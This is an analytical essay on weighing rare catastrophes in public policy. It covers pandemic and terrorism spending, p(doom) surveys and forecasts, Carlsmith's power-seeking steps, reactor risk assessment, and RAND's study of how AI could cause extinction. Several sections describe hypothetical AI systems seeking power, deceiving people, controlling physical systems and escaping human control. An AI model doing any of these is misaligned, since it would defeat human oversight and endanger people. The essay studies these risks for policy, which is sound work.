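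Wiener thinks the better argument for acting early against rare catastrophes is that some mistakes leave nobody to correct them. Many defenders of precaution appeal instead to uncertainty, but governments routinely handle uncertainty by trying a policy and correcting it. The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects experts to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes. He does not favor spending on every imagined catastrophe, and he warns that a careless precaution against one can make another more likely.

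The lack of a precedent also affects how governments are organised, because they tend to create or reform agencies after disasters. The United States set up its Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress reorganised the Federal Emergency Management Agency after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. A disaster that has never happened has prompted no such changes. Responsibility for it is split among several departments, and each can reasonably assume that another is in charge overall. Officials don't lose their jobs for failing to prepare for it, and they can't point to last year's losses when asking for a budget.

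Experience can mislead the agencies that do exist. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They think this habit worsens a more basic difficulty in AI risk analysis, which is that analysts struggle even to list the catastrophes whose probabilities they might estimate.

### COVID-19

None of these excuses applied to pandemics. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and every rich country had a health ministry whose job included epidemics. Leigh lists SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings from before 2020. British planners had ranked pandemic influenza among the country's gravest risks for more than a decade. The United States had a national stockpile of medical supplies but handed out most of its high-grade masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic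 and never fully replaced them. By early 2020, many rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests, had no adequate plan for a surge of patients, and lacked data clean enough to act on quickly.

Whether this was neglect depends on whether preparation would have passed a cost-benefit test before anyone knew the pandemic was coming. Covid-19 killed about a million Americans. At $10 million a life, those deaths represent a loss of $10 trillion, and lost output adds about $1 trillion. If officials had put the chance of such a pandemic at only 1 in 50 a year, the expected loss was around $220 billion a year. A programme costing $10 billion a year would then have been worthwhile if it cut the loss by 5%. Most of the dead were old, and some economists would value their remaining years at less than $10 million. If the value of each life is cut by three-quarters, the programme has to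 reduce the loss by about 14%. Masks and tests would not have stopped the virus, but a 14% reduction is a modest target.

So a precedent and a responsible ministry are not enough to prevent neglect. One possible reason is that the recent warnings had done little harm in most of the countries that later suffered. SARS and MERS killed few people in Europe or North America, so an official who remembered them could conclude that existing arrangements worked. Britain's attention to influenza also fits the Lucretius problem, since a different kind of virus caused the pandemic.

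### Terrorism after 2001

If governments always skimped on rare threats, they would have skimped on terrorism. In the decade after the September 11 attacks, American spending on domestic security rose by a total of more than $1 trillion, according to Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. They ask what the extra money bought, with a formula much like the one for expected loss:

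benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

By 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than before the September 11 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assume that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 percentage points, an estimate they consider generous. They then calculate how often terrorists would have had to succeed without the new measures for the spending to break even.

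| Losses from each attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A car bomb in Times Square | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb in Manhattan | One every 30 years |

The bottom row is the weak point in Mueller and Stewart's case. Someone who believes that terrorists would otherwise set off a nuclear bomb every few decades can defend the whole budget, and that belief can't be refuted from history because no such attack has ever happened. Mueller and Stewart answer that the money should then go to stopping nuclear terrorism, whereas most of it went on guarding against much smaller attacks. That seems right. They also cite a Congressional Research Service analysis, which found that the Department of Homeland Security had often scored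 possible targets by adding the likelihood of an attack to its consequences instead of multiplying them. Under that system, a target can qualify for protection even if the chance of an attack on it is zero.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the habit of mind behind this "probability neglect." As he defines it in *Probability Neglect* (2002), strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and stop asking how likely it is. His evidence includes an experiment in which people wanted about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one. In another, people given a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he argues that terrorists understand this and can produce fear far out of proportion to the harm they are likely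 to do.

Blame has the same effect. A politician who pays for too much security can always say that it worked, while one who pays for too little will be blamed for the next attack. After a natural disaster, voters blame officials for poor relief rather than for too little preparation. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that their agency had shifted towards relief partly because critics had complained about the help victims received after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

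Overreaction to one danger can cause neglect of another. Federal spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, which was held the year before Hurricane Katrina. Spending apparently fell because priorities had shifted to terrorism.

None of this is inevitable. Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much as the United States on domestic security, and Mueller and Stewart see no sign that their politicians suffer for it. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and he won re-election in 1984.

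### Which way AI is likely to go

Governments are more likely to exaggerate a risk, and less likely to neglect it, when there has been a recent and vivid disaster, someone can be blamed for it, and people can see the protection. The invisibility of successful prevention cannot explain the difference, because voters see nothing when a bomb plot is foiled or when a levee holds back a flood.

| | Floods and storms | Pandemics before 2020 | Terrorism after 2001 | AI extinction |
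|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid disaster in recent memory | Often, but it fades | Not in most rich countries | Yes | No |
| Human enemy | No | No | Yes | Only if someone misuses AI |
| Protection that voters can see | Seldom | Seldom | Yes, at every airport | Seldom |
| Large profits from the source of danger | Some, from building on flood plains | Few | No | Yes |

AI extinction looks more like the neglected risks than like terrorism on all of these counts, and the profits at stake set it apart from the other three. It also lacks the electoral penalty that makes politicians overspend on security, because no voters would be left after an extinction.

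A smaller AI disaster could change this quickly. If an AI system helped someone kill a few thousand people, the public would have a vivid example and someone to blame, and ministers would fund a response. They would probably spend the money on preventing a repeat of the attack, as the United States did after the September 11 attacks, and the measures might do little about systems that escape human control. The funding might not last either. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, when pollsters asked for a single top concern, 2% named flood protection. The change in the question may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

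## Whether the probability of AI extinction can be estimated

Ordinary cost-benefit rules need a probability, and there are many estimates for AI extinction. People in the AI industry call the number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven prominent people, ranging from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean permanent disempowerment, and the list gives no dates.

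Researchers have tried to improve on such guesses by surveying many AI specialists, running forecasting tournaments, and breaking the disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each. The resulting estimates are closer together than LeCun's and Yampolskiy's, but still differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The early surveys are now mainly of historical interest. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents saw about a one in three chance that machines of human-level intelligence and beyond would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. These categories include outcomes much less severe than extinction.

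The most often quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

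Grace and colleagues asked other respondents different versions of the question. The version limited to the next 100 years produced a mean of 14.4%. A version about people's inability to control advanced AI produced a median of 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. The narrower risk cannot be more likely than the broader one, since failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many had no settled number in mind. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the version, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

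It is also unclear how much AI researchers know about this question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Field's respondents as two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low p(doom), and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. If so, a median of 5% may reflect hardly anyone's view. The researchers who know the safety literature are not necessarily right either, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read it. Who is asked can affect the average more than anything else. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, for example, gave an average of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event began.

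### Forecasting tournaments

People with a record of accurate predictions might estimate the risk better than people who build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had done unusually well on short-range questions. Participants worked in teams and competed for prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

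The Institute released the results in 2023. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. The organisers had expected months of argument to bring the groups together, but it did not, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. The numbers are also old, because the forecasters stopped updating them a month before the release of ChatGPT.

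*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute then studied the reasons for disagreement among 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. They disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population, over the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become dangerous, and participants could name few events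 that would settle it.

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of some of the tournament's nearer-term predictions, which showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts had expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030 and the superforecasters in about 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a set of AI research benchmarks was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their accuracy on benchmarks is some reason to trust their forecasts of the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of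 extinction risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work separates those two questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Such a catastrophe may fall far short of extinction. If AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

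The chance of such rapid progress is harder to get from the panel. The Institute first reported the experts' answer as a probability of 23%, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The Institute corrected its report after readers objected, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. An analyst who had used the 23% to average the slow and rapid forecasts would have produced a precise figure by mistaking a predicted share of the panel for a probability.

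### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks down how a catastrophe could happen into steps and estimates the probability of each. He considers AI systems that beat the best humans at some task that confers power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make plans and understand how power over people would help carry them out. Each estimate is the probability that a step happens by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table shift every estimate by ten percentage points, with a maximum of 100%.

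| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
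| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Carlsmith's original calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Hardly anyone could show that the third step deserves 40% rather than 50%, yet changes of that size at every step can move the result from under 2% to about 13%. A ten-point change has the most effect where the estimate is low. Raising the third step from 40% to 50% multiplies the result by 1.25, while raising the second from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding how worried to be. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He first published them in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised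 his overall figure to more than 10%.

His figure is also not an estimate of the probability of extinction, because the fifth step requires people to lose power, and some or all of them could survive that.

Critics of this method say that long chains push estimates down. People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so an argument with ten steps, each given 90%, ends at 35% even if every step is practically inevitable. Few people can also predict how their views would change as the steps occurred. Someone who had watched AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage would think differently about whether people could contain them. Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He also points out that his total is a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen without one of his steps, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. But compressing an argument into one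 or two steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He tried shorter versions and kept his probabilities consistent across them. He also worried about his own judgment, because most of the people he discusses AI risk with are already concerned about it.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates replaces each single estimate with a range and gets a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Bates also argues that averages mislead when the inputs are so uncertain. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The average for each step is 50%, which gives an overall risk of 25%. But in three cases out of four, at least one step is very unlikely and the true risk is below 1%. By the same reasoning, Bates concludes that the true risk from AI is probably under 3%. That may be right, but a government deciding whether to buy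 protection should still use the average, because the bad case contributes nearly all of the expected loss. The wide spread is a better argument for finding out which case is real than for using the lower figure.

### The objection of Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use any of these estimates. An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from a reference class, meaning a large set of similar past cases. Astronomers have few large asteroid impacts to count, but they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. AI extinction has neither a reference class nor an accepted theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Such judgement can be very useful when a forecaster has a record of success on similar questions, but nobody has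 such a record for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evidence of the danger may arrive too late, but they respond that governments have to set priorities and already do little planning for some imagined threats, such as alien invasion.

Success on ordinary questions cannot easily substitute for the missing record. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters when the true chance of each is 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, that does not reveal her tenfold exaggeration, because there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if her estimates were right.

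Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, replies that AI can be compared with other cases. These give a chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how they are chosen and combined. This is a fair answer to the claim that the danger is pure invention, but the comparisons settle little, since the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom. The academic literature does not provide a firmer estimate either. Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the papers they reviewed, along with "speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points".

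Malcolm Sharpe, a reader who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, raised a different problem. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if people did nothing. An estimate that included human action would be lower, because people would try to deflect a large asteroid if they saw it coming. With AI, human action is part of the danger, and it is seldom clear what a given p(doom) assumes people will do. One person may say 5% because they think AI is fairly safe, and another because they think it is deadly but expect governments to step in. If a minister took the second person's 5% as a reason not to act, the estimate would be too low.

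### Doing without a number

Defenders of these estimates reply that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a figure, because every budget implies one. A finance ministry that turns down Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety is acting as if the money would reduce the risk by less than their break-even figure of 1 in 65,000, even if no official writes that down. This reply works well for spending but less well for restrictions on companies and citizens. In a free country the state has to justify such restrictions, and being unable to rule out extinction is a poor justification.

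Other branches of policy also rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements from informed people. American nuclear regulators used it in the 1980s to estimate how reactors would behave in severe accidents, and scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used it to advise the government after a volcano began erupting there in 1995. These precedents show that a government can act on judgement when data are scarce. But organisers of such exercises can test their experts on related questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, and volcanologists can learn from other eruptions. Nobody can set a comparable test for AI extinction, though forecasts of smaller AI accidents might eventually provide one.

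Studies that ask experts to estimate AI risks have so far focused on harms less severe than extinction. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The definition of catastrophe included any financial loss above $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so an official who took "catastrophe" to mean something close to extinction would badly misunderstand the result.

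### p(doom) in the press

Few people outside the AI industry had heard of p(doom) before September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more. One circulating figure came from Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%.

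Much of the commentary was scornful. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job as an expert estimate, although there is no field of expertise in predicting AI extinction. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that combining many such hunches only produces another one. She quoted Grace and colleagues' own warning that experts often forecast badly. Her article also shows how easily an estimate's time frame can change when it is repeated. She quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" accurately, but a few lines later gives the same 10% as the chance of destruction by 2030.

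Shendruk is right that averaging estimates cannot remove an error that everyone shares, but it does reduce errors that differ from person to person. The median of many experts' estimates is therefore usually more useful than the opinion of a single expert on television. Her remark that religious predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

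The science writer Philip Ball went further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that people who work in AI have mostly predicted badly and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Experts in the 2022 tournament did predict badly, but they expected too little of AI. LeCun was also an industry insider, and his estimate is one of the lowest published. If working in AI distorts people's judgement, it does not always do so in the same direction.

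### Two mathematicians

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute. He was invited by Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be and thought the stakes were too high to leave the question unresolved. He notes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that would save more than eight million lives on average.

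Gowers sorts the debate into layers, starting with the objections that occur to people when they first hear of the danger, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that until recently he had never got past the first layer. In a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, he mainly argued that a machine would need wants before it could want to kill anybody. He now says his arguments from that time have well-known answers. He had also put off reading about the subject, partly because he feared what he would have to do if it convinced him. He asks how he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he believed in a 30% risk and made no great effort to reduce it.

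Gowers wants readers to check whether their reasons for dismissing the risk have already been answered. This modest aim requires no probability estimate, and he does not argue for a particular view of the risk because he is "far too uncertain about it". His change of mind is not independent evidence of danger, because it owes a good deal to a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote and to people who were already alarmed.

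His fellow mathematician Sergiu Klainerman read the same events differently. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI has produced remarkable proofs but doubts that it can keep redesigning itself until it surpasses people at everything. He argues that today's systems improve at goals people set for them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and that nobody has said what goal would lead a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. This is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden explosion of intelligence, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's argument, in which the dangerous systems need to beat people only at certain tasks and need not invent new sciences. Klainerman expects machines to outperform people at more and more of the tasks used to measure intelligence.

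### What the range can decide

Most of the surveys, tournaments and step-by-step arguments give central figures between a few tenths of a per cent and a little over 10%. How much that uncertainty matters depends on how much the measure being considered costs. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is, and the lives of all Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, as in the earlier calculation. The measure is then worth $330 billion if the risk is 0.1%, $3.3 trillion if it is 1%, and $33 trillion if it is 10%.

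| Cost of the measure | Worth buying at a risk of 0.1%? | At 1%? | At 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | No | Yes | Yes |
| $10 trillion | No | No | Yes |

A government can approve spending $10 billion, or the far smaller cost of a team of analysts, without knowing who is right about p(doom), but it would need to know before deciding whether to spend $10 trillion. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants both urgent investigation and precautions. A chance well below 1% would still justify investigation, but whether a precaution is justified depends on its cost, which could be anything from a few salaries to a large part of the economy.

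The range also does not settle whether to halt AI. With gamma at 2, Jones's limit on acceptable risk is in the middle of the disputed range if AI brings only faster growth, but above nearly all the group estimates if AI also halves the death rate. The range does not settle how AI ranks against pandemics either, because the low end would put AI far down the list and the high end would put it near the top.

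The table also depends on the guess that a measure removes a tenth of the risk. If it removed only a hundredth, the $10 billion would still be well spent at all three levels of risk, but the $1 trillion would be worth spending only if the risk were 10%. Asking more researchers for their p(doom) will not show which guess is closer to the truth.

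## What a serious model of AI extinction risk would contain

To judge how far a measure would reduce the risk, a government has to know which step towards disaster the measure would block. Engineers faced the same problem with nuclear reactors and addressed it with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and gives each a probability. American regulators later disowned the risk estimate from the method's first full-scale use, in 1975, but they still use the method.

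### Lessons from reactor safety

American officials could estimate the harm from a reactor accident long before they could estimate its likelihood. A 1957 study put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but its only evidence that such an accident was very improbable was a poll of experts. An update in the 1960s tried two ways of calculating the odds. One implied that there could be a major accident in every 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. Experts on AI extinction disagree much less than these two methods did. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, published neither estimate, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

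In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team of nearly 60 people produced the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap and branches forward at each safeguard, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards through the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Analysts multiply the faults' probabilities if all of them must happen to cause the failure, and add the probabilities if any one fault is enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

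Suppose that a cooling pipe in an imaginary reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling has two pumps on a single power supply, so it fails if the power fails (1 chance in 1,000) or if both pumps do (1 in 100 each, or 1 in 10,000 together). Its total chance of failure is about 1.1 in 1,000. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, the reactor will release radiation about once in 9 million years. But this assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a shared cause, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, disables both of them in 1 emergency out of 200 (a "common-cause failure"), a release becomes more than five times as likely.

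Critics identified common-cause failures as one of the main weaknesses of WASH-1400. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that its margins of error were far too narrow. They also blamed thin data and poor statistics, and doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. However, Rasmussen's team had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would have made the risk look higher. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. The electricity industry's research institute was more confident, arguing in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee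 Review* that the numbers probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by less than a factor of four.

The study's executive summary caused the most trouble, because it presented reactors as safe compared with other dangers and played down the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979), which had taken over as regulator, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In the same statement, the Commission supported wider use of the method and allowed staff to compare designs and rank accident sequences with it, provided that the study's probabilities were not the main basis for any decision. This distinction was sensible because a comparison between two designs can still be right when an error affects both equally.

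*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in American reactor regulation. Some of the old faults have persisted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that plant owners' assessments covered damage to the reactor core but not spent fuel pools, and that the regulator set no minimum standards for the calculations.

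### Whether AI could kill everyone

A model of AI extinction risk needs at least one scenario in which AI could kill everyone. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND looked for such a scenario in their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explained in Scientific American that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

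The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's conclusion on each of the three means of extinction they examined.

| Means | What the RAND team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely scattered |
| Engineered disease | They could not rule extinction out, or tell whether it was likely | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
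| Deliberate heating of the climate | It is a true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to hide a vast industrial effort |

The RAND team concluded that an AI system could not cause human extinction by accident. It would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

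The four requirements can therefore serve as warning signs. Vermeer notes that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have observed that AI systems can deceive. Power stations and data centres that could run and repair themselves without people would be another warning sign, and officials could look for them without agreeing on p(doom).

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had taken control by forcing a surrender could cause extinction later, at any speed and by any means, not only the three RAND listed.

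This exposes a gap in RAND's work, which examined the final step. An earlier step, in which people lose control, might require far fewer deaths. The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, though, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that could already occupy it. An AI system that ruled people would also still need a reason to kill them and a way to manage without them, which it might have centuries to find. RAND's work is best read as a study of how hard the final step is, and it offers little evidence about the chance of reaching that step.

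### How bad, and how hard to stop

Most AI accidents would fall far short of extinction, so a model also needs a scale of outcomes. Stix and colleagues describe three degrees of loss of control, from deviation to extinction, and use two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the damage it has already set in motion.

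They use economic cost as a stand-in for both. Their scale runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for $550 trillion, and each tenfold rise in cost adds about seven points. The $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control scores 62. It is based on a 2011 American assessment, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The threshold for earthquakes and floods was $100 million. They could estimate the cost of 12 scenarios, and the least expensive comes to $30 billion, so none of the 12 describes the sort of small accident that already happens.

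The scheme has two axes, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both because the scenarios contained so little information about persistence. Every scenario therefore falls on one diagonal line, and a low-cost accident that can't be stopped would look the same as one that ends quickly. The scale's maximum of $550 trillion is also too low. At $10 million a life, American lives alone are worth six times that. These flaws matter little to an official sorting accidents into rough classes, but they make the scores unsuitable for cost-benefit calculations.

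### From hazard to harm

A risk model needs a causal chain from the opening event to the outcome. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sketches chains for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each chain has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass death. Benthall would instead call the virus the hazard. The choice matters because the developer has the first chance to interrupt a chain that begins with the AI model, whereas the health ministry has the first chance if the chain begins with the virus.

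Chin deliberately leaves out probabilities, as Willis and colleagues did, and sorts the risks by seven properties because different risks call for different safeguards. Checking customers' identities, for instance, may stop a would-be poisoner but won't prevent an accident. When many small failures worsen one another, as in a supply-chain collapse, there may be no single chain of events to draw, so Chin recommends methods that study the whole system. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026) instead derives three risk indicators from models of populations and ecosystems.

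Other researchers want to estimate the links as well as draw them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, asks assessors to trace how each of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access could lead to harm in society. Assessors then place likelihood and severity in broad bands and write down their evidence and assumptions. Broad bands are reasonable given the lack of data.

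Stix and colleagues think too little is known about which capabilities and tendencies would lead an AI system to escape control, so they focus on factors that people can already control: where a company deploys the system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. An AI agent that can read a power company's data but cannot change any settings has one fewer way to cause a blackout, whatever its aims.

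"The Loss of Control Playbook" argues that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be an ordinary malfunction as well as an AI system with the wrong aims, so giving AI the right aims would not remove the danger. The paper gives no probability for this. Its argument depends on companies continuing to give AI systems access because it is profitable, which is plausible, but a government could change that.

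### When the model is wrong

Even a careful model can rest on a mistake. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the model is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the model is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the model is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. Then

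P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the model's estimate smaller would change almost nothing. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down in a certain kind of emergency at less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. General Electric's figure would also lead to an answer of about one in a million, given the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one. Getting a lower answer would require checking the reasoning. If reviewers cut the chance of a flaw to one in 10,000, the risk would fall to about one in 10 million.

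The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reached a similar view through experience. In 1979, it instructed staff to note how hard it is to be highly confident in estimates far below the values based on experience.

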